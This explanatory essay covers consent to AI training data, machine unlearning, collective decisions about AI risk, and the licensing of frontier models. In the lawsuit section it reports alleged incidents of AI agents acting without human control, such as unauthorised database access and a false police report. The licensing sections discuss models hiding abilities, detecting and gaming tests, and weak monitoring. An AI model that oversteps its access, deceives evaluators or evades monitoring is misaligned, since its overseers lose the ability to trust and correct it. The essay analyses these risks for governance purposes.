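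EU governments disagreed. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR had never singled out one technology. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text, although noyb lists Germany among the text's supporters. Germany had wanted an impact assessment and looser rules on cookies, and had proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether, so its vote was not a defence of privacy.

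None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. Its two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, and they disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In November 2026 a coalition including the French human rights league (LDH) urged the negotiators not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

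People often confuse Article 88c with an amendment to a different law, the EU's AI Act. Both began in the same package, but Parliament approved the AI Act amendment in June 2026, and it took effect in July, postponing several of the Act's deadlines. The Commission's draft of the amendment also covered sensitive data, but only data that a company deliberately uses to find and correct bias in a system. The amendment did not settle whether a developer may train on Ana's post.

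### Consent in India and model deletion in the United States

India relies more on consent than Europe does. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general ground like legitimate interest, so a company needs consent unless its purpose is on a short list that includes medical emergencies and some public services. In November 2025 the government published the detailed rules and gave companies 18 months to comply with most of the duties.

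But the Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, and one of its illustrations is a woman who reveals personal data while blogging her views. If Ana lived in India, a developer could train on her post without her consent or a balancing test, and she would have no right to object. Rui did not publish the post, so the developer would need his consent for the part about him, unless a research exemption applied. A consent-based law can therefore protect a public post less than a law that lets companies proceed without asking. The Act is much stricter than European law about private data, such as hospital records, where a European company might at least argue that its interests outweigh the patient's.

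The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In several settlements it has made companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC required it to delete those photos, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its children's app had collected without parents' permission.

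An order to delete a model changes the company's incentives in a way that a fine may not. If the model is worth $10 million and the fine for using people's photos is $1 million, the company can treat the fine as the price of the photos. This is what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule, with the state setting the price. Deletion takes away what the company gained, which comes closer to protecting a right to refuse. The authority also doesn't have to work out what each photo was worth.

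The threat of deletion is less convincing against a frontier developer. Everalbum's models did one job and depended on the disputed photos. If one post in a million in a frontier model's training data were unlawful, deleting the model would punish the developer, but it would also take a service away from millions of people and destroy what the model had learned from all the other posts. European authorities can order a model's deletion, and the EDPB's 2024 opinion mentions erasing an entire model as a possible remedy. The authorities would presumably reserve it for a developer that had collected most of its data unlawfully, so a developer that ignored a few thousand objections would have little to fear.

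### What withdrawal can achieve after training

Suppose Ana did consent to training and changes her mind a year later. Under the GDPR, her withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful. The developer must stop relying on her consent, and usually has to erase her data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. The GDPR does not specify what this means for a model that has already learned from her post.

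Authorities disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data that could be erased. Hamburg's regulator argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data, because it contains only numerical weights that represent patterns among fragments of words. On this view, Ana can ask the developer to correct or block answers about her but cannot demand changes to the model. Later that year, the EDPB took the more cautious position that a model is anonymous only if the developer can show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it. The EDPB's view seems better supported, since researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce names, addresses and long passages from their training data. CERRE concludes that erasure is so poorly suited to trained models that developers should plan for it when they design a model.

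The easiest step is to delete Ana's post from the dataset before training the next model. This works well if the developer has kept a record of where the post came from, but it will miss copies that other people have made. The developer may also need to check Ana's identity, which means collecting more data about her. Because frontier developers replace their models often, her post could be gone from their newest model within months, but it would remain in the old one for as long as anyone used it. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

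Meanwhile, the developer can filter the old model's answers. In 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over the chatbot's false statements about him. A filter is quick and cheap, but it also blocks answers about everyone else with the same name. It may fail if a user describes the person without naming them, as in "the baker whom Rui recommended", and it leaves the information in the model.

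Retraining the model from scratch without Ana's post would remove its influence completely, but doing this for every request would be far too expensive. Sharding reduces the cost by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate small model on each. The developer combines the models' answers, and when Ana withdraws, it retrains only the model trained on her post. This saves less as more people withdraw. If 60 people do so and their posts are spread at random, the developer should expect to retrain about 95 per cent of the models (1 − (19/20)⁶⁰). Twenty small models are also usually much less capable than one large model trained on everything, so sharding suits a simple classifier better than a frontier chatbot.

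Developers therefore hope to use approximate unlearning, which changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the post. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the text in its dataset more probable. A common form of unlearning makes the text to be forgotten less probable, while continuing ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. If L measures how badly the model predicts a text, the developer minimises −L(forget) + λL(retain), where λ sets how much preserving those abilities counts. If λ is too small, the model gets worse at everything, and if it is too large, the model forgets very little.

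Tests suggest that these methods often hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models treated with methods that try to preserve their other abilities kept, on average, 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers quantised the models, storing each weight less precisely to reduce the cost of running them, the figure rose to 83 per cent because unlearning had changed the weights only slightly. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding to one decimal place turns both into 0.4 and undoes the change.

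Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried another way to recover forgotten facts. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted, then asked about others that the models could not have worked out from the first group. The models regained 88 per cent of their pre-unlearning accuracy. If unlearning had removed the information, teaching a model some of the facts should not have brought back the rest.

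Both groups used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and newer unlearning methods may do better. An outsider needs a copy of the weights to quantise or retrain a model in this way, so a developer can prevent this by keeping the weights private. The developer might still bring the information back by accident when it compresses the model to save money. If anyone can download the weights, Ana should assume that a determined person could undo the unlearning.

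Ana's single post is probably an easier case than the collections of text and facts in these experiments. Models memorise text that appears many times in their training data much more readily than text that appears once, so the model may never have been able to repeat her post. That also makes it hard for the developer to prove to her that unlearning has worked, because the model might have given the same answers before. Even complete removal would not stop a model from inferring things about Ana from data about other people.

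## Why individual consent fails for shared harms, and what could replace it

Consent works best when a decision concerns one identifiable person and one particular act. Suppose a man uses an AI program to turn a colleague's photograph into a sexual image and wants to post it online. He knows whose permission he needs, she can understand what he is asking, and nobody else has to agree. If she refuses, nobody loses anything they had a right to. American law largely follows this reasoning. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without the person's consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

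Consent protects people much less when one person's agreement exposes others, or when everybody has to bear the same danger.

### What other people's data reveals

Suppose Ana, the baker in Lisbon, has nine colleagues, and a health insurer wants to know how badly flour dust has damaged each baker's lungs. Her colleagues all let the insurer use readings from a breathing app, but Ana refuses. Since she breathes the same air, the insurer can estimate her condition from theirs.

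*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to measure how much Ana's refusal protects her. It defines leaked information as the reduction in a company's average squared error when it estimates something about a person. Suppose lung damage has a variance of 1 among bakers, any two colleagues' damage has a correlation of 0.9, and each reading contains random error that also has a variance of 1. The average of nine colleagues' readings then has a variance of (1 + 8 × 0.9 + 1)/9, or about 1.02. These readings remove 0.9²/1.02, or 79 per cent, of the squared error in the insurer's estimate of Ana's lung damage. Her own reading alone would have removed 50 per cent, and adding it to the other nine would raise the total only to 83 per cent.

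This also affects what she would charge for her data. If Ana would lose $100 from the insurer knowing her condition exactly, sharing her reading costs her $50 when nobody else has shared, but less than $4 once her colleagues have. She might then sell it for $5 because she has little privacy left to protect, though an observer could conclude that she hardly cares about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that prices this low can lead people to share too much, and that competition between platforms does not solve the problem. Under some conditions, people would be better off if nobody could trade data.

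The result depends on how alike people are. With a correlation of 0.3, the nine colleagues' readings would remove only 18 per cent of the error, and even a million would remove no more than 30 per cent. Ana's refusal would still protect most of what the insurer wanted to know.

Other people's data can help a person as well as harm her. Shared data can teach consumers which products suit them, according to *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), though a platform still does not need to compensate anyone for the harm that one person's data does to another. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models both effects through prices. Suppose an insurer can charge $100, which everybody would pay, or $300, which only some would. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana would pay $300, it expects $90 from the higher price, so it charges her $100. If her colleagues'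 data raise its estimate to 40 per cent, it expects $120 and charges her $300. A customer for whom the data lowered the estimate from 40 to 30 per cent would pay $100 instead of $300.

Sun finds that the best rule in this model, better than either a ban on sharing or no rule, lets each customer refuse to have her price set using someone else's record. The rule restores the conditions under which consent works, because a price is a particular decision about an identifiable person. But Ana would need to be able to find out how the insurer had set her price, and the law would have to stop the insurer from treating her refusal as a bad sign.

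Some harms do not come from a decision about anyone in particular. In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) compares them to industrial pollution. His main example is political groups' use of Facebook data to aim false advertisements at American voters in 2016. The advertisements probably did not change many votes, but if they had changed the result, the harm would have fallen on everybody the winner governed, including people who had never used Facebook. A better contract between Facebook and its users would not have protected them. Nor would paying users for their data, since that would only divide the proceeds of something that harmed others between Facebook and its users.

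Ben-Shahar would borrow from environmental law instead. The state could require permits for data collection, tax it, or make companies pay the full social cost of leaks and carry insurance against them. He acknowledges that limits on collection also prevent useful services. A tax would avoid a ban, but officials would have to estimate how much harm each kind of data causes, which is much harder for a collection of old Facebook posts than for a tonne of carbon.

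Consent is often weak even when the only person at risk is the one who clicks "accept". *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) argues that American companies treat silence as agreement, while Europe requires a clear act of consent, which gives people more requests than they can consider. Solove admits on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that after 25 years of studying privacy he still does not know enough to choose well. He would need to question a company's engineers and inspect its algorithms and security, then do the same for thousands of other organisations.

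He would keep consent anyway, because some people want to trade their data for discounts and he thinks the law should respect that. But consent would give a company only a weak permission. The company would have to ask properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. The last duty could protect Ana even though she agreed to nothing, if the law extended it to people who aren't the company's customers.

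### When everyone must agree to a danger

People do not usually ask for consent before putting strangers at risk. *Risk Ethics* says that most people would condemn a driver with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian but accept one with a 1 in 1 billion chance, since otherwise nobody could drive. If driving required every American's consent and only one person in a million refused, about 340 people would each have vetoed it.

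The American philosopher Robert Nozick took up this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that people have strong rights against being harmed, but saw no obvious way to decide how likely a harm must be before risking it violates those rights. He considered three ways of treating a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone injured, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, injured or not.

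Nozick thought that compensating the injured was not always enough. If anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it, people would live in fear, and those who were never injured would get nothing for their fear. This is a reason to forbid some acts outright. But a ban can be unfair to the people it restricts. If society forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, although he might never have hurt anybody, Nozick thought it should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. It would owe nothing to someone it stopped from playing Russian roulette on other people.

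Suppose that an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Nobody could be compensated afterwards, so the developer would have to pay people for bearing the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, each person should receive $1,000 a year, or $8 trillion in total for 8 billion people, which no developer could pay. If the chance were 1 in 1 billion, each person would receive one cent a year, or $80 million in total, which a large developer could easily afford.

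The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose experts put the danger at 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have misunderstood the model and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, and the bill rises to $800 billion. That figure still excludes future generations, whom nobody can pay.

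If the developer cannot compensate people for the risk it exposes them to, Nozick's approach points towards a ban. The developer could then ask to be compensated for the ban, but its claim would be weaker than that of the man with epilepsy, because training a frontier model is not an ordinary part of life as driving is. A patient waiting for a drug that the model might have discovered would have a stronger claim than the developer.

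Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, thinks that an ethics based on rights can still explain which risks are acceptable, and treats the problem as partly about how a society is organised. Sven Ove Hansson takes a similar view. He holds that everybody has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. A pedestrian accepts some danger from cars, and in return ambulances can reach her and shops can get deliveries. She may also drive, which puts other people at similar risk.

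Hansson's test can apply even when compensation is impossible, because people can benefit from the system without first being injured. But the deadly model would have trouble passing. A handful of companies would impose the risk on billions of people who could not impose anything similar in return. A farmer without electricity would face the same chance of death as a shareholder and get far less from the model. The arrangement would be fairer if the developer shared the gains widely, for example through cheap medicines. Even then, AI as a whole could benefit the farmer while one reckless model did not, so it would make sense to ask whether people could have most of the benefits without that model.

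Hansson's approach handles driving better than a universal veto does, and it is more useful than Nozick's when nobody can be compensated. But it does not settle who should judge whether the system is fair. If the developer decides this itself, the people at risk get very little in return for losing their veto.

### Data trusts and collective bargaining

People could decide together rather than individually. Viljoen argues in *Democratic Data* that proposals to give individuals more control over their data, or more money for it, overlook the fact that data is valuable because of how it relates people to one another across a population.

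A data trust would give independent trustees the power to decide who may use its members' data and on what terms. Ana's colleagues could each pass their readings to a trust, which would have the time and expertise to question the insurer. In 2018 and 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested the idea in three government-funded pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich. The pilots produced designs and recommendations but no working trust, and much of the data was not about individuals.

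UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data from 500,000 volunteers, is a larger test of stewardship, although it is not legally a data trust. Volunteers gave broad consent to health research when they joined, and the charity decides which researchers may use the data. Scientists have published thousands of studies with it. In 2023 the *Observer* reported that insurance companies had used the data, despite an earlier assurance that insurers would not get access. The charity replied that the data did not identify anyone and that the volunteers had agreed to approved research by companies. Both sides may have been partly right, because broad consent lets a steward make choices that some volunteers never expected.

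A trust that served only its members could also make things worse for Ana by selling her colleagues' readings at a high price. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a remedy in which an intermediary transforms each person's data before passing it on, removing what it reveals about others. Unlike anonymisation, this aims to protect Ana rather than the colleague who shared the data. Transforming ordinary writing in this way would be difficult. A developer could also avoid the trust if it could copy similar text from the open web.

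Collective bargaining has achieved more, at least for people whose work a company needs. In 2023 about 11,500 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days. Their new contract stopped studios from requiring them to use AI or from treating AI-written text as a writer's source material. It did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, but the union reserved the right to object. Actors, whose union has about 160,000 members, struck for 118 days that year and won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas of performers.

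The actors gained the most where consent already works fairly well, since a digital replica copies one identifiable person for a particular production. Both unions could also stop film production until the studios agreed, while people whose posts a developer copied years ago have nothing similar to withhold. The deal also bound the 22 per cent of voting actors who voted against it.

### Assemblies, elected bodies and minorities

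A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends discussing AI in Europe. They wrote a report on their hopes and fears, but no government had to follow it. An assembly this small can also miss minority views. If 2 per cent of the population holds a view, there is a 30 per cent chance that none of the 60 members does (0.98⁶⁰).

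A larger experiment in 2023 affected a model more directly. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a test model on the result and found it less biased than one trained on the company's own principles, and about as good at language and mathematics. This shows that a developer can turn public opinion into training instructions without making the model less useful. But participants voted online with little chance to deliberate. Anthropic decided what to ask, so they voted on how a chatbot should behave but had no say in whether the company should build more powerful ones.

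Ireland has given assemblies more influence by linking them to public votes. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. An assembly on AI could write a proposal for a parliament or the public to accept or reject, which would give the result a mandate that 60 or 99 people lack.

Elected bodies already decide whether whole communities should live with serious hazards. Finland gives a municipality a veto over nuclear facilities on its land. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, a small town that already earned tax revenue from two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel. Parliament approved the decision by 159 votes to 3. The arrangement comes fairly close to meeting Hansson's test, because the people nearest the danger also received much of the benefit and could have refused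 the store.

In the United States, by contrast, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for the country's nuclear waste. In 2002 it overrode the objections of the state's governor by 306 votes to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate. Members from other states had a reason to vote for a site outside their own. Nevada continued to oppose the site, and the federal government later stopped funding the project.

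Nevada's experience supports a common objection to public approval, that a majority can vote to endanger a minority. A constitution can limit this by protecting certain rights, requiring a larger majority, or giving the most exposed people a veto, as Finland does. These protections are harder to apply to frontier AI, because no single town is next to the hazard. A catastrophe could affect everybody, but Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's population, elect the legislature with the most power over the leading American developers.

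A refusal can override a minority too. If 60 per cent of voters reject a powerful model, the other 40 per cent lose whatever it would have done for them, which may include help with treating an illness. When everyone has to share a danger, no rule can give each person what they want. A stronger case for elected bodies is that voters can remove their members and the bodies can change their decisions. That helps less if a decision leads to an irreversible disaster, which is a good reason to require more than a bare majority before allowing that kind of risk.

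### Asking a court to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to limit frontier AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best it had on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

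Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the developers' statements, including Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control, such as unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the general public. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

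A public nuisance claim avoids the problem of individual consent, because the plaintiffs do not have to show that each person at risk refused. They must still show a loss of their own. California lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits suing claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. It will be much harder to persuade a judge to freeze an industry because of harm that mostly has not happened yet.

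The suit also raises the question of who speaks for the public. Nobody elected the four nonprofits, and if they won, one judge's order would bind people who want better models as well as people who fear them. The plaintiffs could fairly reply that nobody elected the developers either, and that Congress has made no decision for them to defer to. Congress may yet act, since the Democrats won control of it in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI. An order would also leave developers outside the case, including those in China, free to continue.

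State attorneys general have a better claim to represent the public, and many of them are elected. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of causing the attack on Hugging Face by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. This lets the court judge a particular event rather than a general fear about future models. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI for an order against self-improving models unless the company could ensure that they shared human values.

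Florida and the eight states would therefore let OpenAI continue if it met certain conditions. Somebody would have to decide whether it had met them, probably again for each new model. A court is poorly equipped to do that because it hears from experts only when the parties bring them.

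## How a licence for advanced AI would work

A licensing authority could employ its own experts and check each new model without waiting for somebody to sue. Governments already license aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses all three as patterns for licensing AI. Aviation officials approve an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacturer's production of copies. A drug must pass several stages of trials, and officials keep monitoring it after it goes on sale. A reactor's owner needs permission to build it and permission to run it.

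### From application to appeal

Suppose Congress has passed a law requiring a licence for any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a company called Larch wants to train a model in the United States. Larch plans to use 50,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run will take about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so Larch has to apply for a licence before it starts.

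Companies other than Larch may also need a licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the work into setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and describes how each stage could need its own licence. If Larch rents its chips, the cloud company would need a licence for the data centre, and Larch would need one licence to train the model there and another to release it. The government could instead require only the release licence, and refuse it if Larch had trained the model carelessly. That would mean less paperwork, but a refusal would come too late if a spy had already stolen the model.

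To get permission for release, Larch would file a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives an idea of what one might contain. One part makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as if models detect tests more often than it thinks. The whole report is 186 pages long, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

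The authority would then test the model or hire someone else to test it. At present, outsiders test frontier models only if the developer lets them, and mostly on the developer's terms. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access and ran a few of its own tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary. A licensing authority could refuse to consider an application until it had the access it needed, and could publish its findings without the developer's agreement.

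If the authority approved Larch's model, it would probably attach conditions. Larch might have to protect the model's weights, watch for misuse and report serious incidents. For the first two months, the authority might let Larch supply the model only to the people who defend power grids and hospitals from hackers. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, favours this kind of staged release. Somebody would also have to check that Larch kept to the conditions. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

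Suppose that three months after release, a criminal uses the model to break into a bank. The authority suspends the licence for 30 days while it investigates, and Larch asks a court to lift the suspension. Sexton wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible as far as possible, which would also limit the harm from a mistaken block. Larch can switch the model off within hours if it runs it on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, people can keep using their copies whatever the authority decides.

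### Licensing the model, the company or the use

Larch needed a licence because of the size of its training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this is the wrong trigger. SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in September 2024, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That month, OpenAI introduced o1, which did better than earlier models by generating a long chain of reasoning before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

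The operations are also hard to count. Suppose Larch trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, after using another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to generate artificial training data. Larch needs a licence only if the operations used to generate the data count. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count a training run that crashed halfway, or the later training of a model that keeps learning while customers use it. If two states decided differently, the same model could need a licence in only one of them.

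The law could instead require a licence for models with a dangerous ability, such as skill at designing viruses. But developers that looked for this ability would then risk needing a licence, and they could avoid that risk by not looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would discourage research into risks that the public has few other ways to learn about.

They would regulate the company instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research last year, or plans to this year. The law could apply to everything such a company does, including things that no test of a single model would reveal. Larch might guard a secret training method badly, for example, or use an unreleased model to trade shares. It might own a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each could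 pass a test on its own, but together they might help somebody build a weapon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. Officials can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. METR came to a similar view after its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. It judged that assessing a company periodically was a much more promising way to find misalignment risks than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

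Larch could try to escape a company-based law by splitting $1.5 billion of research between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be easy to notice in so small an industry. They worry more that dangerous abilities could spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion, and admit that they don't have a very good answer to this. Their sample wording counts only research aimed at models that could match or surpass typical human reasoning, so the law would still have to define models to some extent, and officials would have to decide which projects qualify. Those decisions would matter much more for a company near the threshold than for one that spends $20 billion.

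Other people would regulate particular uses of AI rather than its developers. The same model can write a birthday card or choose a patient's dose, and only the second use seems to need inspection. Officials who already oversee hospitals and aircraft know what can go wrong there, and developers would stay free to experiment. This approach works well for harms that depend on the setting, because a hospital can test whether a model chooses safe doses for its own patients. But if the model learned to deceive people during training, the hospital would be unlikely to discover it. Licensing uses also would not stop terrorists from designing a virus with a model, since they would not apply for a licence.

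Rules on use can also burden far more people. HB 1709, a Texas bill considered in 2025, would have required companies to write an impact assessment if they used AI in decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is partly a drafting fault, since a law could cover only the decision about whom to hire. A country can also combine the approaches by licensing frontier developers as companies and leaving doses to the medical regulator.

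### Permission, notice and publication

A rule creates a licence only if the developer must wait for officials' permission before releasing a model. If a developer can send officials its safety case on Monday and release the model on Tuesday without a reply, it has only notified them. A duty to register would put the developer on an official list, and a duty to publish would let everyone read the safety case, but neither would let officials refuse permission.

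California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires developers to publish information and notify the state. Its main rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, but SB 53 gives it no power to block a release.

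The European Union's AI Act goes further, though it does not require a licence for frontier models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, and it can order them to withdraw a model.

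The Act also bans some uses of AI and requires checks before a company sells AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring. Companies can do most of these checks themselves, but some products need a certificate from an outside body, which is closer to a licence. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

China comes closest to licensing models before release. Since 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but officials examine the service and the company waits for the result, so in practice it is a form of permission. More than 300 services had completed the process by the end of 2024. Much of the assessment covers political and other content that the government prohibits. The rules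 do not cover models used only within a company, so they would do little about a dangerous model that was never released to the public.

### What an imperfect test would catch

Any licensing system that depends on testing will sometimes license dangerous models and refuse safe ones. Suppose the authority tests 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. It stops 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 of the 95 safe ones, and lets 1 dangerous model through. About 70 per cent of the models it stops are safe, but only about 1 per cent of the models that reach the public are dangerous, compared with 5 per cent without testing.

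The test stops about 2.4 safe models for every dangerous one, so it is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than 2.4 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If only 1 model in 1,000 were dangerous, the test would stop about 125 safe models for every dangerous one. It would still be worthwhile if a dangerous release did $1 trillion of harm on average and holding back a safe model cost $1 billion.

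Adding a second, equally accurate test reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the authority blocks only models that fail both tests, it stops about 1 safe model (95 × 0.1²) but lets through nearly 2 of the 5 dangerous ones (5 × (1 − 0.8²)). If it blocks models that fail either test, it will usually catch all 5 dangerous ones, but it will also stop about 18 safe ones. These figures assume that the tests make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass both.

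The authority would have to limit retakes too. If random variation gives a dangerous model a 20 per cent chance of passing a test on each attempt, it has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.8³). A sensible rule would let Larch reapply only after it had changed the model or found a fault in the test.

China's technical requirements limit both kinds of mistake. A service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of prohibited questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones. Officials can measure this because they wrote the questions and know which ones the service should refuse. They have no comparable collection of models that they know to be dangerous, so nobody can say what share of them a test for misalignment would catch.

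### How hard the evidence is to judge

METR has come closer than most outsiders to doing a licensing authority's work. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

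An official's decision on a review like this would depend on the legal standard. The official would approve the model if it only had to be probably safe, but would have to refuse if the developer had to prove it safe. An approval that relied on the model's limited abilities would also give the official little evidence about the next, more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company had left out of the public version. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They had little other access and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

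METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, benefited from greater access, drawing on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Even so, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could not judge the evidence for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

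METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed in a later paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a licence had required Anthropic to pause at that threshold, METR and Anthropic might have disagreed about whether it had to.

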